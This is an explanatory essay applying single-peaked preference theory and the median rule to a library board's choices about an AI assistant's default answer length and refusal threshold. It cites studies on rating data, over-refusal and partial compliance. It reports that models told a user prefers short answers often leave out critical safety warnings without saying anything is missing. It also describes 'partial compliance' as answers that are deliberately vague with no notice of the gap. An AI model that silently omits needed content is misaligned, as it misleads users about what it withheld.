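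Miguel Ballester and Guillaume Haeringer proved that there are only two such obstacles. The first is a set of three alternatives, each of which some voter ranks last among the three. The second is a pair of voters like Ruth and Omar, who rank three alternatives in opposite orders but both prefer some fourth alternative to the middle one of the three. A set of rankings that contains neither obstacle is single-peaked on some axis.

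John Bartholdi and Michael Trick gave an efficient test for single-peaked preferences in 1986. Preferences are single-peaked on an axis when each voter's top two alternatives are next to each other on it, her top three are consecutive, and so on. The test writes each of these sets as a row of zeros and ones, with one column for each alternative, and looks for a column order that makes the ones in every row consecutive. Computer scientists already had a fast method for this problem.

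Bruno Escoffier, Jérôme Lang and Meltem Öztürk published a faster algorithm in 2008 that builds the axis from the outside in, starting with the alternatives that voters rank last. Its running time is proportional to the number of voters times the number of alternatives, about the time it takes to read the ballots. Trick had extended the test to trees in 1989.

Single-crossing preferences also have a short list of forbidden patterns, which Robert Bredereck, Jiehua Chen and Gerhard Woeginger identified in 2013. In one, four voters hold between them all four possible combinations of rankings on two pairs of alternatives. When preferences are single-crossing, the voters can be lined up so that the ranking of each pair switches at most once along the line, which allows at most three combinations.

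A successful test shows only that the collected rankings fit some axis. Any two rankings of three alternatives pass, so a small board learns little from passing. The members' rankings may also change before the next vote, so the board needs a reason to expect future preferences to fit the same axis.

### How close is close enough

In a large group, a few voters will almost always have rankings that are not single-peaked on the same axis as everyone else's. In 1969, Richard Niemi proposed measuring proximity to single-peakedness as the largest share of voters whose rankings fit a single axis. If 85 of 100 voters fit the best axis, the proximity is 0.85.

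The minimum possible value of this number depends on the number of alternatives. With k alternatives there are k! possible axes, and any given ranking is single-peaked on 2^(k − 1) of them. Averaged over all axes, the share of voters who fit is 2^(k − 1)/k!, so the best axis fits at least that share. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) gives this minimum as 2/3 for three alternatives, 1/3 for four and 2/15 for five. A proximity of 0.7 is therefore close to the minimum with three alternatives, but well above it with five.

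Other measures count how many alternatives must be removed, or how many swaps of neighbouring alternatives must be made in the voters' rankings, before an axis fits. Counting swaps distinguishes a voter with one pair out of place from a voter whose ranking bears no relation to the axis, while both count the same under Niemi's measure. Gábor Erdélyi, Martin Lackner and Andreas Pfandler showed that finding the smallest number of voters to remove is computationally hard in general, whereas finding the smallest number of alternatives to remove is easy. When there are few alternatives, the voter problem can be solved by checking every axis. Five alternatives have only 60 axes to check, since reversing an axis changes nothing.

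If the board uses the median rule on the best-fitting axis, Niemi's share is the proportion of members who certainly have no reason to lie.

### Evidence from polls and elections

List and colleagues measured proximity to single-peakedness in deliberative polls. In such a poll, researchers interview a random sample of the public and invite its members to spend a weekend discussing an issue. Participants receive balanced briefing material, talk in randomly assigned small groups with neutral moderators, and question competing experts and policy makers. At the end, the researchers interview the participants again.

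The participants' rankings came closer to single-peakedness over the weekend. The change was greater on issues that had received less public attention beforehand, and among participants who seemed to have learnt more. Agreement about what to do did not generally increase, so it does not fully explain the change. A before-and-after comparison cannot show which part of the weekend made the difference, but the link with learning suggests that the change was not only a matter of people becoming more polite to one another.

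One possible explanation is that discussion leads people to see an issue in the same terms. In List and colleagues' energy example, participants may come to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment. Coal is cheap and dirty, wind is clean and expensive, and gas lies between them. People can then disagree sharply about the best option while still placing the options in the same order along one axis. Another explanation is that people copy the rankings of politicians they identify with, which requires much less thought.

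Critics object that agreeing on an axis is a lot to ask of a diverse public. Someone who worries mainly about imported fuel might reasonably rank coal first, wind second and foreign gas last, but that ranking doesn't fit the axis the others share. Discussion might bring such a person into line by pushing their concern aside.

The poll researchers were mainly interested in majority cycles, and a small departure from single-peakedness does not make these much more likely. In their simulations with 101 voters and three alternatives, a majority winner became more likely as proximity to single-peakedness rose.

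Elections with many candidates fit a single axis much less well. In 2013 Xin Sui, Alex Francois-Nienaber and Craig Boutilier searched for the axes that best fit the ballots from two Irish constituencies. They found the rankings far from single-peaked on any one axis, but nearly single-peaked in two dimensions. The poor fit on one axis is partly due to the length of the ballots. With nine candidates, the best axis is guaranteed to fit only 0.07 percent of ballots, and a voter who orders two hopeless candidates carelessly may no longer fit.

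The test is also easier to pass in two dimensions. Four candidates can be placed in a plane so that none lies between two others, and then every ranking counts as multidimensional single-peaked. This is impossible with nine or more candidates, so a good fit is informative. Voters could then use coordinatewise medians, but someone would first have to place every candidate on both axes, and the rule might choose a position that no candidate holds.

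## Response length as a single-peaked choice

Answers can be ordered by length, whereas candidates in an election have no natural order. Suppose the library puts an AI assistant on its website, and the board must choose how many words a typical answer should have. If each member's preferences over length are single-peaked, no member can gain by misreporting their preferred length under the median rule. This assumption is reasonable for a single question, but one person can have two peaks when the same length setting covers many questions.

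### One prompt, one peak

A prompt is the text that a user sends to the assistant. For a fixed prompt, the value of a *w*-word answer to one reader is

U(w) = B(w) − C(w),

where B is the benefit of the detail and C is the cost of reading it.

1. The benefit is concave, meaning that each extra word adds less than the one before. A good answer gives the most useful facts first.
2. The cost is convex. Each extra word takes at least as much effort as the one before, because attention flags.
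3. The net gain from one more word therefore shrinks as the answer grows. Once it is negative it stays negative, so U rises to a single peak and falls from there on.

If Ruth's benefit from a w-word answer is 100 ln w and reading each word lowers her utility by half a unit, an additional word changes her utility by about 100/w − 0.5, which reaches zero at her peak of 200 words. Her utility is 411 at 100 words, 430 at 200 and 399 at 400. If Omar gets the same benefit but each word lowers his utility by a full unit, his peak is 100 words. The board needs to know only the two peaks.

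The derivation fails when the benefit rises in jumps. Suppose Ingrid asks how to appeal against a parking fine. Thirty words are enough to tell her whom to phone, and 600 would let her write the appeal herself, but 300 would give her the phone number and an unusable half of the instructions. If the phone number is worth 10, the full instructions are worth 40, and reading takes away 1 for every 30 words, then answers of 30, 300 and 600 words are worth 9, 0 and 20 to her. She prefers both the shortest and the longest answer to the middle one, so her preferences are not single-peaked.

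### One setting for many prompts

The best length also depends on the prompt. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) collects 304 prompts for which a very short answer is enough, such as questions about capital cities, requests for a one-line command, and messages too vague to answer without asking for clarification. Across the 76 models tested, the typical excess over a minimal answer varied by about a factor of ten. A request for an explanation needs a much longer answer than these prompts do.

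Suppose half of Ruth's prompts call for 50 words and half for 500, and the board must choose one length for all of them. Her average loss depends on how her dissatisfaction grows with the distance from each prompt's ideal length.

| Loss on each prompt | Setting of 50 | Setting of 275 | Setting of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square of the distance | 101,250 | 50,625 | 101,250 |
| Distance | 225 | 225 | 225 |
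| Square root of the distance | 10.6 | 15 | 10.6 |

If Ruth's losses grow with the square of distance, she has one peak, at 275 words. If they grow in proportion to distance, she is equally happy with every setting from 50 to 500. If they grow with the square root of distance, she has two peaks, and 275 is the worst setting between them. Square-root losses describe someone who finds an answer of the wrong length nearly useless, whether it misses by 200 words or 400.

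All three kinds of loss give single-peaked preferences on any one prompt, but an average of single-peaked functions can have several peaks. Averaging does preserve concavity, so if a voter's satisfaction is concave in length for every prompt, her average satisfaction has one peak or one flat top. Concavity depends on the strength of her preferences, so no ranking of lengths for a single prompt can confirm it.

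Ruth can gain by lying because her preferences have two peaks. To avoid a tie between them, suppose 55 percent of her prompts call for 50 words and the rest call for 500. With square-root losses, her average loss is 9.5 at 50 words, 11.7 at 500 and 15 at 275, so her favourite setting is 50. Omar reports 275 and Ingrid reports 500. If Ruth reports 50, the median is 275, the worst of the three for her. If she reports 500, the median is 500, which she prefers. Had Ingrid reported 50, Ruth would have done best by honestly reporting 50, so she has to guess what the others will report.

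A flat top does less harm. If Ruth is equally happy with anything from 50 to 500 words, she can safely report any number in that range. But the outcome may be inefficient. If Ruth and Omar both have this flat top and happen to report 50, the median is 50, even if Ingrid wants 400, which would be better for her and no worse for them.

The board could avoid two peaks by voting on separate lengths for quick factual questions and for requests that need an explanation. Ruth would report 50 for the first and 500 for the second. Taking the median report for each kind is strategyproof as long as nobody's best length for one kind of prompt depends on the setting for the other. The assistant would then have to sort prompts into the two kinds correctly.

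Alternatively, the setting could be relative, such as "shorter than usual". Ruth might be content with "usual" if the assistant can tell which prompts need 50 words and which need 500. This makes a single peak more plausible, but it means trusting the assistant to judge what to leave out.

That judgment is not yet reliable. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono 2026) tested five models on 100 everyday decisions. In one, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a generator, so a safe answer has to warn about carbon monoxide. When the assistant's stored notes about the user included the line "Prefers short, simple answers", every model left out critical information more often. The share of answers with such an omission rose from 16 to 64 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the worst case, and from 4 to 12 percent for GPT-6 Luna, the best. AI models wrote the scenarios and judged the answers,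 and Cahyono was the only human reviewer, so the exact shares are uncertain. Still, someone who asks for short answers probably doesn't have cases like the generator in mind. Short answers can also be safe, since Gemini, given the same stored note, kept a safety warning in a 23-word answer about the generator.

### What people reward when they rate answers

The best evidence on many people's preferences over response length comes from PRISM, a public data set collected in late 2023. Crowdworkers from many countries said what they wanted from AI systems and then held several conversations with them. They began each conversation with their own prompt, received replies from up to four models, and scored each reply from 1 to 100.

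Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed 29,347 of these answers, written by 21 models and rated by 1,396 people. They compared answers to the same prompt, so differences between people and between questions could not distort the result. After they controlled for which model wrote the answer, its position on the screen and eleven other features of the text, an answer one standard deviation longer received 5.56 more points, the strongest association of any feature. The gap between a participant's highest and lowest rating in a conversation was typically 52 points.

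Response length was also more strongly associated with ratings for longer prompts and in conversations about controversial topics, as one would expect if the best length depends on the question.

Longer answers usually contain more information, so these figures don't show that people prefer length itself. When participants later compared two answers from the same model, the association fell to 1.84 points. But *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to clinical cases were systematically longer, even where they were no better on the criteria that matter for safety.

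Participants could also comment in their own words. Chen and colleagues detected at least one request for shorter answers from 7 percent of people and at least one for longer answers from 24 percent. Both shares are probably too low, because a human check suggested that the text-matching rules caught only about a fifth of such requests.

### Why these ratings cannot show a peak

PRISM instructed its models to keep their answers under 50 words. This was meant to limit the influence of length and avoid tiring people, according to *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up experiment with some of the same participants. The models did not always comply, and the median answer in Chen and colleagues' sample was 57 words long.

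Over such a narrow range, people with very different peaks behave alike. Omar's peak is 100 words and Ruth's is 200, but both would rate a 60-word answer above a 30-word one, as would someone whose satisfaction kept rising with length. The ratings mainly cover the rising side of each person's preferences, and the requests for longer answers may come from people who wanted 80 words as well as from people who wanted 800. The estimate of 5.56 points also comes from a model that fits a single slope to the logarithm of length, so it cannot show whether satisfaction peaks.

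Studies with longer answers give some hints of a falling side, but none of them settles the matter.

- Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024), in *PARIKSHA*, had people compare pairs of answers in ten Indian languages. The longer answer's advantage grew with the difference in length but shrank once the difference passed 100 words. No answer was meant to exceed 300 words, and the researchers suspected that some of the longest contained gibberish.
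- In tutoring conversations with an AI, *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that students showed the least understanding after the longest quarter of the replies. But a badly confused student may simply get a longer explanation.
- Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 professionals to judge 15 AI answers to reasoning questions, each from 42 to 150 words long. When the AI was wrong, people noticed the error 54 percent of the time for medium answers, 25 percent for short ones and 31 percent for long ones.

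The study by Friedman and colleagues comes closest to the experiment the board would need, because every participant saw several lengths. But the uncertainty ranges overlap, and the 15 answers covered three lengths and two kinds of correctness, so there were only two or three answers for each combination. They also measured how well people judged the answers, not which answers they liked, and the two can differ. They cite an earlier study in which people preferred more help from an AI but did better on a test when they had a moderate amount.

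No published experiment seems to have asked the same people to rank answers to the same prompt over a wide range of lengths. In such an experiment, one model could answer each prompt in 50, 150, 400 and 1,000 words, and participants would rank the four answers. A ranking is single-peaked if no length is ranked below both a shorter and a longer one, which is the triple test for a known axis. A random ranking would pass a third of the time, so the share that pass would have to be well above that to be evidence of single-peaked preferences. PRISM's ratings of up to four answers per prompt cannot replace this experiment, since the answers come from different models and a middle-length answer may come last only because a weaker model wrote it.

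A further experiment would have to ask people to choose one length for a mixture of prompts. Even if everyone had a single peak for each prompt, some might have two peaks for the mixture, as Ruth does.

### People who do not know their peak

Strategyproofness removes a voter's motive to misstate her peak but doesn't help her find it, and the evidence suggests that many people would have to guess where it is.

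Before the PRISM participants talked to any model, they rated the importance of seven attributes of its answers, including factuality, creativity and helpfulness. The survey had no question about length. Chen and colleagues found that people's relative priorities among these attributes did not predict how much they rewarded length. However, people who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, even when those requests came from earlier conversations. A board that wants to know people's favourite length should therefore ask about length directly rather than about general values.

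In one study of health conversations, though, direct questions were a misleading guide to preferred length. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) reports that participants tended to say they valued longer, more comprehensive answers, but were also more likely to report scanning them for the relevant parts. If someone asks for 500 words but reads only 150, their peak is unclear, yet a vote would record it as 500.

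The board might instead try to infer each person's peak from her ratings. Chen and colleagues' main analysis indicates that people differ stably in how much they reward length. The average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9 percent of people would reward shorter answers even within PRISM's narrow range. But a typical participant had only six conversations, far too few to identify these people. Across all the features studied, weights estimated from one half of a person's conversations were almost uncorrelated with those from the other half.

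The ratings are also unstable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked in PRISM for people who had rated nearly identical exchanges more than once. In 136 of 683 pairs, a fifth of the total, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. They then examined 44 of these cases in which the prompt, answer and model were identical, and the scores differed by 15 to 90 points. One person gave a routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues selected these 44 cases for their inconsistency, so they don't show how common such swings are. The 136 pairs are better evidence of that.

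Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some of these scores reflect no preference, and that people make up others on the spot from whatever comes to mind. A greeting may be an extreme case, since it contains little to like or dislike. Someone who has to choose between 150 and 250 words for an average answer may be in a similar position.

How much this matters to the board depends on the kind of error. If Ruth reports 300 when her true peak is 200, the median moves by at most 100 words, and often not at all. Independent errors partly cancel in a large group, but shared errors don't. If everybody unknowingly overstates their peak by 100 words because long answers sound thorough, the median is 100 words too high.

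### A personal setting and a shared default

If every user can set their own answer length, the group has nothing to decide. Each person gets the length they ask for, so nobody gains by asking for one they don't want. A vote may still make sense for the default length, which applies to users who haven't chosen one.

Assistants differ in how much they write. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), the median first reply was 191 words for Claude, 151 for ChatGPT and 87 for Gemini. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) found that Claude's voice replies were about a third as long as its text replies, and Gemini's and Grok's about a ninth as long, while GPT's were about the same length in both.

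Users can influence response length mostly by describing what they want in words. Chen and colleagues mention settings pages and custom instructions, which typically invite broad terms such as "concise". Kirk and colleagues note that deployed systems usually put such information in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's own message. A word like "concise" indicates a direction but not a specific length, so two people who choose it may have different peaks.

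People's preferences over the default can change when they are able to override it. Suppose changing the setting bothers a user as much as an answer that misses her peak by 50 words. She will keep a default within 50 words of her peak and change any other. Her loss therefore grows with the default's distance from her peak up to 50 words, then stays constant. She still can't gain by misreporting her peak under the median rule, because moving the default away from her peak never helps her.

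But the median loses some of its other advantages. Suppose five patrons have peaks at 100, 100, 300, 500 and 600 words, so the median is 300.

- Without a personal setting, the total loss is 900 words at a default of 300 and 1,100 at a default of 100.
- With one, the total is 200 at a default of 300 and 150 at a default of 100.

Two patrons now prefer 100 to 300, one prefers 300, and the other two don't care because they will change the setting anyway. The median therefore no longer beats every alternative in a majority vote, and the best default is the one that the fewest people need to change. The patron who wants 500 words could also report 100 to help a friend without losing anything herself, and the default would become 100. Patrons who don't know that the setting exists still bear the full loss from a default that doesn't suit them, so the default matters most to them.

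Letting users correct single answers reduces the loss from a bad default, but it can also make the vote on the default manipulable. For example, if 55 percent of Ruth's prompts again call for 50 words and the rest for 500, and her loss is the distance in words from the right length, then 50 words is her only peak without corrections. If she can ask for a shorter or longer version of any answer, at a loss of 50 words per request, her average loss is 22.5 at a default of 50, 27.5 at 500 and 50 at 275, where she has to correct every answer. She has two peaks again, and the same reason to report 500 when Omar reports 275 and Ingrid reports 500.

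An answer that is too short is also easier to correct than one that is too long, because a reader can ask for more but can't get back the time spent on 400 unwanted words. This favours a short default, provided that readers notice when something is missing. In Cahyono's tests with the stored request for short answers, between 78 and 96 percent of the answers that lacked a critical item didn't indicate that anything was missing.

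Cahyono tried two remedies on a harder version of the test, in which the notes also described the user as anxious and the user asked the assistant to keep things simple. The first told the model never to leave out anything critical and to say in one line if details were missing. It cut the share of answers with an unannounced gap to between 2 and 8 percent, but much of the missing content stayed missing. The second had the model list the points the user must know and only then consider the user's preferences, which restored more of the content in four of the five models. A board could combine the second remedy with a vote, letting the median vote set the length of everything except the must-know points.

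## Refusal thresholds as a single-peaked choice

The library's assistant will also receive requests that it perhaps should decline. Suppose a separate model, called a classifier, scores each request by its estimated risk, and the assistant answers only if the score is at or below a refusal threshold that the board chooses. Thresholds lie on a line, as response lengths do, but a member's preferences over them are single-peaked only if her view of the requests fits the classifier's ordering of them.

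### One change of sign

Suppose the classifier sorts requests into five classes, with class 1 the least risky. Under a threshold of *t*, the assistant answers requests in classes 1 to *t* and refuses the rest, so the board has six thresholds to choose from, 0 to 5.

A member's net benefit from a class, b, is the value she sees in answering those requests minus the harm she expects, compared with refusing them. It can include benefits and harms to other people. Her value for a threshold is the sum over the classes that the assistant answers:

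U(t) = b₁ + b₂ + … + b_t, with U(0) = 0.

Suppose that no class has a net benefit of exactly zero.

1. Raising the threshold from t − 1 to t adds b_t and changes nothing else.
2. If the net benefits are positive up to class k and negative after it, U rises with every step up to k and falls with every step beyond it. The member's preferences are single-peaked, and her peak is k.
3. If a class with a negative benefit comes anywhere before one with a positive benefit, then somewhere a negative class comes directly before a positive one. The threshold that stops at that negative class is worse than both of its neighbours, so the member's preferences are not single-peaked.

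Omar's net benefits from request classes 1 to 5 are 4, 2, 1, −1 and −6. His totals for the thresholds 0 to 5 are 0, 4, 6, 7, 6 and 0, so his peak is 3. If requests in class 2 became ten times as common, his benefit from them would rise from 2 to 20, but his peak would still be 3. Members whose net benefits change sign only once, from positive to negative, can find their peaks without knowing how often each kind of request arrives. Ruth sees a net benefit only in class 1, so her peak is 1.

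### A member with two peaks

Ingrid worries about cheating and privacy more than about physical danger, which the classifier treats as the greater risk.

| Class | Typical requests | Ingrid's net benefit | Her total if the threshold is here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | opening hours, book recommendations | +1 | 1 |
| 2 | essays that pupils could hand in as their own | −2 | −1 |
| 3 | details about private individuals | −1 | −2 |
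| 4 | doses and interactions of medicines | +2 | 0 |
| 5 | household chemicals that are dangerous together | +2 | 2 |

A threshold of 0 also gives her a total of 0. Her favourite threshold is 5, but she has a second peak at 1, and her worst option is 3.

If Ruth reports 1, Omar 3 and Ingrid 5, the median is 3. If Ingrid reports 1 instead, the median is 1, and her total rises from −2 to 1. Had Ruth reported 4, the same lie would have hurt Ingrid, because the threshold would have been 3, worth −2 to her, instead of 4, worth 0. Since Ingrid's preferences have two peaks, she has to guess the other reports to choose her best one, as with response length.

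The board could avoid this by voting on each class separately. Ingrid's value is a sum over classes, so her preferences are separable, and a majority vote on each class is strategyproof. Ruth approves class 1, Omar classes 1 to 3, and Ingrid classes 1, 4 and 5, so only class 1 passes. When all members have a single peak, these votes produce the median threshold, because a majority approves a class exactly when the median peak is at or above it.

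With members like Ingrid, however, the approved classes may not form a threshold. If Ruth shared Ingrid's views, the assistant would refuse classes 2 and 3 but answer 4 and 5. A patron who was refused could then try making the request sound more dangerous to get an answer. A board that wants to prevent this must require a threshold, and it then needs members with single-peaked preferences.

### What the risk score has to get right

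A member may like some of the answers to requests with the same score and dislike others. Only her average benefit at each score matters for the threshold, and for her preferences to be single-peaked, this average must change sign at most once, from positive to negative.

One case where it does is a score that estimates the probability *p* that a request leads to harm. Suppose an answer to a harmless request is worth B to a member, an answer to a harmful one costs her H, and neither depends on the score. Her average benefit at score *p* is

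(1 − p)B − pH = B − p(B + H),

which falls steadily and reaches zero at p = B/(B + H). If Ruth thinks a harmful answer is 19 times as bad as a harmless one is good, her peak is 0.05. If Omar puts the ratio at 4, his peak is 0.2. They disagree a great deal about harm, but each has one peak. The probabilities don't even have to be accurate, as long as a higher score means a larger share of harmful requests.

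The argument fails if the severity of harm varies with the score. Suppose 1% of requests with a score of 0.01 are misused, and each misuse does 500 times as much harm as a harmless answer does good. The average benefit of answering these requests is 0.99 − 5 = −4.01. If each misuse at a score of 0.3 does only as much harm as a harmless answer does good, the average benefit there is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so the average benefit goes from negative to positive as the score rises.

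A designer could replace the probability with an estimate of expected harm, but people also disagree about which harms are worse. A single order of the classes suits every member only if their approved sets are nested, meaning that for any two members, one approves every class the other does. If Ruth approved medicines but not essays, and Omar essays but not medicines, either order would give one of them a minus before a plus. When the sets are nested, the board can find a suitable order by ranking the classes from most to fewest approvals.

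This gives the board an easy test. The board asks each member whether the assistant should answer requests in each of the five classes, and a member passes if she never says yes after a no. Only 6 of the 32 possible sets of answers pass, so random answers would pass about 19 percent of the time. The board should repeat the test whenever the classifier changes, because a new classifier may put the same requests in a different order.

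### Separate thresholds for separate topics

Ingrid's two peaks come from mixing schoolwork, privacy and medicines on one scale. If each topic had its own threshold, she could report a low one for schoolwork and a high one for medicines. Her preferences would also be separable, because her total is a sum over requests and each threshold affects only the answers in its own topic. Taking the median for each topic is then strategyproof if everyone's benefits change sign at most once within each topic.

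Separability fails if people can get the same information through two topics. Suppose someone who wants to misuse a medicine can ask about it as a medicine or as a chemical. Omar values answers to honest questions at 3 for medicines and 2 for chemicals, and puts the harm from misuse at 4 whether one route is open or both.

| | Chemistry answered | Chemistry refused |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines answered | 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
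| Medicines refused | 2 − 4 = −2 | 0 |

Omar wants the assistant to answer the medicine questions if it answers the chemistry questions, and to refuse them otherwise. His best vote on medicines therefore depends on the result for chemistry, which he has to guess. The board can reduce this problem by defining topics by the information an answer reveals instead of the wording of the question, so that one threshold covers both sets of questions.

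### Partial answers

An assistant can also give a partial answer. If a user asks which household chemicals are dangerous together, it could warn that some cleaning products release poisonous gas when mixed, without naming them. No single refusal threshold describes this policy, so partial answers add options that lie off the threshold axis.

The board can accommodate them with two thresholds. The assistant answers in full up to class *s*, answers in part from there up to class *t*, and refuses the rest. Let f be a member's net benefit from full answers to a class and p her net benefit from partial ones. Her total is then

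(the sum of f − p over classes 1 to s) + (the sum of p over classes 1 to t).

Each part depends on only one threshold, so the sign argument applies to each separately. The member wants full answers as long as they are better than partial ones, and partial answers as long as they are better than refusals. If both differences in value change sign at most once, from positive to negative, the board can take the median of the members' preferred values for each threshold.

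A difficulty remains, because *s* can't be higher than *t*. Suppose that Ruth dislikes partial answers, and that there are only three classes.

| Class | Full answer | Partial answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

Ruth's best policy is to answer classes 1 and 2 in full and refuse class 3, so she reports (2, 2). Omar reports (1, 3) and Ingrid (3, 3). The medians are 2 and 3, so the assistant partially answers class 3, and Ruth's total is 3 + 1 − 2 = 2. If she reports (3, 3) instead, the assistant answers everything in full, and her total is 3.

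Ruth can gain by lying because she ranks a partial answer to class 3 below both a full answer and a refusal. If nobody ranks partial answers last for any class, then anyone who prefers a full answer to a partial one for some class also finds a partial answer at least as good as a refusal. The two thresholds are then in the right order, and this reason to lie disappears.

The best evidence on what people think of partial answers comes from *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which 480 participants in the United States judged 3,840 chatbot responses. Each participant read a request with an assigned motive, harmless or malicious, and rated the response on seven-point scales. The five kinds of response were flat refusal, refusal with an explanation, redirection to a safer topic, partial compliance and full compliance.

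Participants liked full compliance best, even when the assigned motive was malicious. Every kind of refusal lowered their ratings, but partial compliance lowered positive ratings by less than half as much as flat refusal did. On average, participants therefore rated partial compliance between flat refusal and full compliance, as single-peakedness requires. But no participant saw two kinds of response to the same request, so the study can't show how many individuals would rank partial compliance last.

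Flat refusals were also among the responses that most reduced people's willingness to use the chatbot again. If patrons leave after a refusal about medicines, they also miss the help the assistant would have given them on other topics, so the total benefit is no longer a simple sum over requests.

Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as a response that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague, with no statement that anything is missing. That may explain part of its appeal, since people who don't notice a refusal can't resent it. A patron who needs the missing detail is worse off if she doesn't know to look elsewhere. A board could require partial answers to include a statement that something is missing, but the ratings may not apply to that version.

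### How people divide over strictness

Chen and colleagues report that PRISM participants in 2023 rated the importance of safety at 80.5 out of 100 on average. Participants' scores for particular answers were also associated with refusal language, which the survey had not asked about. Neither result identifies anyone's refusal threshold, since two people who both care a great deal about safety may want the assistant to refuse different requests.

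The follow-up, PRISM-X, is more informative about strictness. In September 2025, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 of the participants, from 52 countries, and showed them the few sentences they had written in 2023 to describe their ideal AI system. The researchers used a language model to extract contrasts from these statements, such as warm against impersonal, and grouped the contrasts into six dimensions. One dimension, content restriction and safety filtering, runs from strong guardrails to an open, uncensored system. People volunteered this contrast, which suggests that strictness is a dimension on which they differ.

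The participants' wishes were also fairly stable. Of the 530, 92 percent agreed that their old statement still represented their preferences, although the share who used language models every day had risen from 5 to 32 percent. Almost half edited the text when invited to, usually lightly. Some edits tightened limits on harmful content, and others softened absolute rules or made them depend on the topic. Of twenty clusters of wishes, only the wish for personalized guidance became significantly more common. But a general statement is easy to agree with, and someone might still agree with hers after changing her mind about particular requests.

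The analysis sorts statements by pole, so it does not distinguish a person who wants to refuse only class 5 from one who wants to refuse everything above class 1. PRISM-X participants gave full rankings, but they ranked four AI models they had talked to, not levels of strictness.

AI developers have also begun to ask the public directly. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise in which about 1,000 people living in 19 countries each ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts. OpenAI compared these rankings with those of a model told to apply the Model Spec, the document that describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. People agreed with that model about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, where an assistant's strictness is likely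 to matter.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) reports the reasons behind such rankings. Participants rated criteria for a good response from −10 to 10 and could add their own. In one prompt, a manager who thought women too emotional for leadership asked how to avoid hiring them without being sued. On average, participants favoured a warning about the legal risks, a clear moral objection and a neutral tone that did not scold. They opposed helping him do this legally. A choice between answering and refusing leaves out most of these preferences because it doesn't cover what the assistant says when it declines. A moral objection is also hard to combine with a neutral tone.

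These are full rankings, but the four responses did not represent four degrees of strictness. Three expressed different opinions about the best answer, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth. In a follow-up, 982 people each ranked three responses, but these were an original response and two rewrites of it.

Researchers could still get closer to a test with the published data. For prompts about refusals or graphic content, they could have independent judges order the four responses from strictest to most permissive, then count how many participants' rankings are single-peaked in that order. As with the four answer lengths, random rankings would pass a third of the time. Only about 17 people took part for each prompt, so one prompt would provide little evidence, but Hitzig and colleagues kept 986 prompts. To test preferences over thresholds, researchers would also have to order the prompts by risk and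 check whether people who accept an answer to a riskier prompt also accept answers to the safer ones.

### People who bear the harm but have no vote

Suppose three patrons with peaks of 3, 4 and 5 vote on the threshold. The median rule sets it at 4, and the assistant then answers questions about private individuals. A man uses it to find the new address of a former partner who is hiding from him. If each patron gains one unit from such answers and she loses ten, the threshold benefits every voter but does more harm than good overall, because the median rule is efficient only for the voters.

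Personal settings largely resolved the question of response length, but they don't help here, because strict settings on the woman's account don't limit what her former partner can find out.

The evidence gives little reason to rely on patrons to account for harm to others when they vote. Defenders of the vote can point out that net benefits may include such harm, so a patron who worries about it can report a lower peak, and the median rule gives her no incentive to misreport. But participants in the study of refusals preferred full compliance even for requests with a malicious motive, although they were playing a role and the requests were phrased neutrally. OpenAI acknowledges that its participants judged single prompts without necessarily considering wider effects, such as large-scale political persuasion.

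A more dependable safeguard is a limit on permissiveness, or safety floor, that the library fixes before the vote. If the limit is 2, the three patrons get a threshold of 2 instead of 4. The designer imposes the limit by moving the phantoms at the permissive end of the scale down to it, so the rule remains strategyproof.

As with the permitted library hours, the library should announce the limit first, then ask for each voter's favourite among the permitted thresholds. Suppose the limit is 3. Over the thresholds 0 to 3, Ingrid's totals are 0, 1, −1 and −2, so she has a single peak at 1 and can safely report it. If the library asks for overall favourites and caps the result afterwards, Ruth reports 1, Omar 3 and Ingrid 5. These again give 3, and Ingrid has the same reason to lie as before.

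The limit also should not depend on the votes. Suppose the library resets the threshold to 2 whenever the median is above 3. With peaks of 3, 4 and 5, the median is 4, so the threshold becomes 2. If the patron who wants 4 reports 3 instead, the median is 3 and the threshold stays at 3. She prefers 3 to 2, so she gains by misreporting.

OpenAI's exercise was a consultation followed by a review, in which the company adopted some of the changes that participants' rankings suggested, deferred others, and set some aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. OpenAI says it is less likely to change the rules with the most authority, especially those that apply across its platform. Such a review can catch risks that participants overlooked, but theorems about medians do not apply to it, and someone who expects her view to be discounted has a reason to exaggerate it.

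Whoever sets a fixed limit may be making the real decision, because if the limit lies below every voter's peak, the outcome is the limit. The board has to defend the limit on its own merits, for instance by citing harm to people outside the vote, and let the vote decide among the remaining thresholds.

### Who belongs to the electorate

The theorems take the list of voters as given. Suppose 60 residents use the assistant and want a threshold of 4, while 90 others never use it and want 2. A vote among users gives 4, a vote among all residents gives 2, and both votes are strategyproof.

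Users know best how refusals hurt them, but they also gain most from permissive answers. Non-users may pay for the service through their taxes and may suffer from what others learn from it, but they are less likely to know what people ask it. Letting everyone who could be harmed vote is the most direct way to address the complaint about non-voters, but it makes the electorate hard to define, since the woman in hiding may live in another town.

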